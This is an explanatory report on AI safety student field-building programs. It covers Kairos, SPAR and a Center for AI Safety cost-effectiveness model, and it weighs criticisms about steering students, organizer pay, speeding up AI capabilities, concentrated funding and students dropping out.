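*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, goes further and estimates how much research a program produces. It measures this in quality-adjusted research years. One is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them). Work on a more relevant topic counts for more, and a PhD student's work counts for a tenth as much as a research scientist's.

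The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. Without the program, their research would have had no relevance to safety. The expected gain is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 years per student, which is 11.6 years for the whole program, or 58 years per $1 million.

The full model adjusts for students' ability, their choice of topic, the chance that they leave AI and the time before they start. It applies these adjustments to an invented student group, based on the expensive and very active ones at universities such as Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The table compares the result with other ways to spend the money, including a workshop for professionals at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The Center for AI Safety assessed the workshop separately.

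| Program | Cost | Adjusted research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One exceptional PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
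| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

The student group does about as well as funding an exceptional scientist directly, at $7,000 per adjusted year, but far worse than the workshop. This is in large part because, in the model, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year done today. The Center for AI Safety justifies this discount by arguing that early researchers can shape a young field. It acknowledges that others would put more weight on later research, which can use more advanced AI systems.

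These results depend heavily on guesswork. The Center says that most of the inputs came from "a short moment of thought" and some later adjustment. The final answer could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter. The hypothetical group also benefits from PhD students, whom real organizers struggle to attract, and it costs about 25 times Kairos's rough average of $14,000 a group. The model was not built to estimate whether a cheap club with a few committed undergraduates would do better or worse per dollar.

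The model also leaves out some kinds of benefit. The Center for AI Safety notes that its measure gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. A student who goes into policy, or who later runs a research program, adds little or nothing to the total.

Covarrubias suspected that spillovers were the main effect such models miss. He gave no examples, but they could include a member who persuades a friend to apply for a fellowship, or an organizer who goes on to found another program. He thought one person working less than a third of their time could build a moderately detailed model in under two months. He particularly wanted to know how well outreach to professors and graduate students worked. Spillovers could raise the estimate considerably, but how much is uncertain until somebody measures them.

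### When more people come on their own

The recent jump in SPAR applications, including strong ones, may also be changing the share of people who would not have entered the field otherwise. Kairos reports that many people across its programs credit recent events in AI for their interest. SPAR now has well over 500 places for 6,000 applicants, so it can accept roughly one in twelve, or slightly more.

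If capable students increasingly hear about AI safety from the news, fewer of them need a club to introduce them to it. The share of any group's successful members who would not have entered the field without the group would then fall, and each added person would cost more. This is an inference, as Kairos has not published an estimate of the effect.

However, interest alone does not get anyone a job, and most SPAR applicants will be turned away. A group that gives a rejected student a first project, or persuades them to apply again, may make a bigger difference than it did when places were easier to get. The value of groups would then shift from introducing students to the subject toward helping those already interested.

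Placement counts don't show which of these possibilities is true. Suppose a program places ten people one year, half of whom would not have entered the field otherwise. The next year it places fifteen, but that share falls to a third. Its published count has risen by 50%, but it added five people to the field in each year.

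## What harm could the groups and their funding do?

Most of the detailed criticism of student groups dates from 2023, when Kairos did not yet exist and many students came to AI safety through EA clubs. Newer objections concern Kairos itself, and readers raised several of them under its September 2026 announcement of the $50 million grant.

### Steering students toward a conclusion

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group described how he came to believe that AI safety was the most important problem in the world. Three months after getting involved with EA, he went to San Francisco, with his flight paid, for a conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety mattered most. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded, and he went home convinced. After several months and some rereading of EA's critics,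 he decided that he had been "duped".

As president, he did something similar to others. In the last week of an introductory fellowship he led, he asked the five students which problem they thought was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. He pushed the two who chose AI safety, neither of whom had any background in AI, to apply for conferences, advanced courses and the Global Challenges Project's workshops. He did not follow up with the other three. If facilitators do this every semester, a club that presents itself as open to every cause will fill up with people who chose AI safety.

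Commenters disputed how much this proved. One said that two students out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested checking instead whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they may worry most about climate change. An organizer at the University of Waterloo had seen none of these problems, although that group ran no introductory fellowship. But a student elsewhere reported an "almost identical experience" and had left a club over it. Dave suspected that he was overestimating facilitators' influence, since the students who stay may have already leaned toward those views. These few personal accounts can't show how common the problem was.

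One commenter summed up the main charge as groups presenting EA as an open question and then steering students toward approved answers. The commenter added that this is no argument against funding groups that are open about their focus on AI, which seems right. A student who cares most about malaria can see that a club with AI safety in its name is for something else, and organizers of leading groups already favor naming catastrophic risk in their advertising.

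Being open about the subject has a drawback, though. When another commenter proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA, someone replied that this could make groupthink worse, because people with different priorities would stop meeting each other. At least some members of an EA club thought AI was the wrong thing to work on, and an AI safety club will have fewer such members. It can still steer its members' views on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether to work at an AI company.

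A university AI safety group can cut itself off from critics. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's group, wrote in early plans that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", according to a *Washington Post* report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023. He was worried about the group's reputation. But professors who doubt the case for AI safety are the people on campus best able to find mistakes in it. By the time of the report, Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular AI safety course, taught by a postdoctoral researcher, which would give students another place to learn about the subject.

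Dave's complaint about retreats applies almost unchanged to AI safety groups. He argued that newcomers at a retreat are in an unfamiliar place among confident people who know more than they do, with no time to look up counterarguments, and that disagreeing feels risky. Afterward, he argued, they have to talk themselves out of a view they never properly examined. Kairos now runs the workshops Dave sent his students to. It expected to hold six in person between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each. Kairos considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to switch to working on it full-time. If it is right, workshops do change people's plans, but the cause could be good arguments or social pressure.

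The head of CEA's university groups team rejected the idea that retreats work mainly by suspending people's judgment. They said that most people never set aside time to think about large questions, and that meeting someone who has changed careers makes a career change seem possible. Another commenter who had worked with CFAR, which teaches reasoning skills, said its workshops were deliberately just as intense, but that the staff taught only how to think and never pushed a conclusion about AI, even though many of them held one. An AI safety workshop can't copy this completely, because its purpose is to bring people into a particular field.

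It can still present the other side. Commenters suggested pairing each reading with one that argues the opposite, and asking facilitators to act like philosophy lecturers, who want students to understand an argument whether or not they accept it. In 2023 the Global Challenges Project told visitors to its homepage that they were right to be skeptical. CEA posed counterarguments to organizers in interviews, and its most common reason for turning a group down was that the organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding them. Kairos could ask Pathfinder applicants for the best objection to the case for AI safety, which would take very little effort.

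Groups also face pressure to favor results they can count, and no curriculum removes it. One commenter observed that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Kairos, for example, uses a count of jobs as its headline result.

### Outside money and student pay

Nitasha Tiku's *Washington Post* report was mainly about money. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started, had put nearly half a billion dollars into developing talent to fight "rogue AI". Its new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and covered up to $100,000 of a group's annual expenses.

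Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy replied on the EA Forum, under a discussion post by Lizka (2023), *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. He wrote that the half-billion figure was about right for all of Open Philanthropy's AI spending over eight years, if one included somewhat broader work on EA and existential risk. Less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups and courses. The $80,000 was a prorated maximum for a student who took a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city. He gave one American group's budget of $7,500 a year as typical, with about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat.

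Gertler was right that the headline figures were misleading about an ordinary club, but part-time pay was still generous. At the time, Open Philanthropy advertised $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time undergraduates in the United States, and most organizers it funded worked 15 hours a week or less. Assuming a full-time year of 2,000 hours, that is $22.50 to $40 an hour, so a student working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks would have earned roughly $10,000 to $18,000. A commenter on Dave's post remembered campus jobs at Haverford College paying $9 to $10 an hour. Dave called his own pay "outrageous" and said it had not made him take the job more seriously.

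The money might also distort organizers' judgment. One commenter argued that high pay attracts students who mainly want the money, and that a club, unlike a company, has no performance reviews to catch them. Someone else pointed out that organizers had to apply individually and pass an interview. Another worry was that people paid to promote AI safety may gradually come to believe in it, because it is uncomfortable to promote something they don't believe in. If many of them then take jobs in the field, they will bring that bias with them.

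However, one organizer said that being paid had at least doubled the hours they spent on their club and made them feel more responsible for it. Open Philanthropy's surveys also suggest that pay increases effort, although Rose called the average effect "not enormous". Some students could not have organized without the stipend. The surveys were about effort, so they don't test the worry about beliefs.

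Much of this pay has since ended. Undergraduates who applied after December 2024 could no longer get stipends, although some graduate students still can. The change makes the groups look more like other student clubs, but Jason, a commenter on Rose's announcement, warned that unpaid organizing favors students with family money. He added that organizing seems to be a common first step toward a job in the field. He would have kept stipends at normal campus wages for students in financial need. Dave had also proposed stipends based on need. CEA's team lead was sympathetic but had found need hard to track. Jason thought American universities' financial aid records would be a usable, if imperfect, guide.

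If Kairos hires regional organizers as planned, the worry that pay could affect judgment may soon apply to fewer but more influential people, though this argument does not appear in any of the sources.

The percentages are also no answer to critics who object to what the money is for. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's team on AI ethics, told the *Post* that the conversation had been "hijacked", drawing attention away from harms such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Gertler replied that those harms deserve a strong response too, and that they partly share a cause with the risks safety groups focus on, which is that AI systems often fail to behave as their designers intend. Neither offered evidence about whether students who join a safety club lose interest in present-day harms.

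### Training people who speed up AI

Safety clubs teach machine learning, which can be used to make AI systems safer or more powerful. The *Post* reported that the clubs also help students find jobs at AI start-ups. A commenter on Kairos's 2026 announcement asked how it would keep its trainees from helping AI companies move faster. The commenter imagined that the current pace of AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers (people who make AI more powerful) for every safety researcher, and asked whether a program that trains one of each would speed up or slow down that progress.

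The commenter gave no totals, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, a program adds 100 of each, and AI becomes dangerous after 9,000 researcher-years of capabilities work.

| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 900 | 1,000 |
| Safety researchers | 100 | 200 |
| Safety's share of all researchers | 10% | 16.7% |
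| Years until dangerous AI | 10 | 9 |
| Safety research done by then, in researcher-years | 1,000 | 1,800 |

So AI progress speeds up, and the dangerous system arrives a year earlier. An organizer who knows Kairos's programs but doesn't work there replied that safety is the more neglected side, so training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher is probably still worth it. The table supports this, since safety's share rises and 80% more safety research gets done in time. But the organizer's argument is about safety's share of the work, not the absolute pace the commenter asked about.

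Which of them matters more depends on what is scarce. If safety research is scarce, the program helps as long as it trains more than one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. If governments are short of time to pass laws and reach agreements, the lost year does real harm, and more research may not make up for it. The commenter had suggested that political work might be the bottleneck. The program would leave the pace unchanged only if it added no capabilities researchers.

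The example is greatly simplified. It assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and it counts every trainee as an extra worker, although a company that couldn't hire a trainee might hire someone else, since the high salaries attract many applicants. The table could instead understate the harm, because it leaves out the commenter's first worry, that good safety work may itself let companies move faster.

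The organizer also thought that Kairos's true ratio was much better than one to one. The organizer said that Kairos screens for people who care about how AI turns out and encourages them to ask whether they should work on safety at an AI company at all. Kairos supports policy work as well as research. The commenter was not satisfied and wanted a robust program to encourage people to leave if they think they are making things worse. Kairos counts about 80 jobs, but only at employers it considers committed to safety, so readers can't tell from that figure how many trainees went to build more powerful AI.

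### One organization and one main funder

Two other commenters worried about Kairos's growth. One warned that an organization that grows too quickly must be ready to fire people, or its leaders may no longer know how to steer it. The other thought that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and probably overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each. SPAR can count the research projects its participants finish, but it is less obvious how to judge a special projects team with a broad mandate and, in Kairos's words, "a large initial budget".

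Kairos is giving each core program its own staff, forming an operations team and spending more on governance. It calls its new projects bets and says it will change them if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. That approach is sensible for a workshop series, but it could disrupt a student group that has planned its year around Kairos's support.

Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have taken part in field-building programs or applied for jobs. A few American field-building organizations were testing it in September 2026, and Kairos wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates. It might later handle joint applications to research programs and track what happens to people afterward. There is some demand for such a database. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), the director of another field-building organization sketched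 a similar tool but said it might be overkill. A commenter replied that Talent Commons was almost exactly what the director had described.

Kairos describes the database as "consent-first". Candidates can see everything on their profiles, add to it, and leave whenever they like. These are good protections against errors and secret notes. They would be weaker if Talent Commons succeeded, because leaving a database that every employer searches would hurt a candidate's chances of being hired.

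That is an inference, and so is the broader worry about concentration, which no commenter on the announcement raised. Until July 2025, an organizer who got on badly with Kairos could still ask Open Philanthropy for money. Now Kairos may mentor a student, decide their group's budget, invite them to a workshop and pass their name to employers. Nothing suggests that Kairos has abused this position. But a student who depends on it this much has good reason not to criticize it, and one staff member's mistaken judgment could affect that student for a long time.

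The practical case for a single specialist is still strong. An organization that already mentors organizers and meets them at retreats learns things that a distant grantmaker can't, which is partly why Open Philanthropy handed its student groups to others. Kairos can also limit and track most groups' spending through its capped cards.

Groups are also cheap enough to keep going if Kairos refuses to fund them. By Gertler's figures, a club without a retreat needs about $4,500 a year. A commenter on Dave's post explained that British student unions have a common budget for clubs and offer them free help from staff. A club that was turned down could hold fewer dinners, but a graduate student who needed the stipend would have a harder time.

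Kairos in turn depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which it thanks for its funding and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Funders often advise the organizations they support, and this one knows the field well. But if the two share a mistaken view about which people the field lacks, few others could fund a different approach.

According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next wave of Coefficient Giving's funding depends on two stock market listings. This could cause two problems, though both are inferences. First, a fall in AI share prices could shrink the budget for safety work just after Kairos had hired many more people, although Kairos's two-year grant gives it some protection. Second, donors who profit when AI companies succeed could be reluctant to fund people who want to slow those companies down.

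### What students risk

Some of the people now moving quickly into AI safety have dropped out of university, which Kairos calls "highly risky". Kairos doesn't say how many have dropped out or what happened to those who then found no work in the field.

Students hear similar advice from the AI industry. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* (2026) reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI advised promising students to join AI labs before finishing their degrees, because people hired that way had performed exceptionally well. But those people already had job offers, while a student who leaves to apply for fellowships has no guarantee of being accepted. SPAR rejects more than 90% of its applicants.

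A student may still have good reasons to drop out. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years may think that a degree will soon be worth less and that waiting is the bigger risk. But the decision then rests on a forecast that the student can hardly check and may have first heard from a club or at a workshop. If the forecast is wrong, the student bears most of the consequences. Dave took several months to change his mind after his retreat, and a student who had dropped out in the meantime would have had more to undo. A leave of absence is safer if the university allows one. Open Philanthropy's highest stipends were for students on gap years, so people in the field have long known of this option.

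Some students also lose friends. At the retreat Dave attended, friendships seemed to depend on appearing to have an impact. The student who reported an almost identical experience had enjoyed everyone's company but became estranged from the club because others would not discuss criticisms of AI safety. CEA's team lead had often felt out of place at early retreats, and was glad to return to another community where people would argue against the ideas. The team lead encouraged others to keep such a community too.
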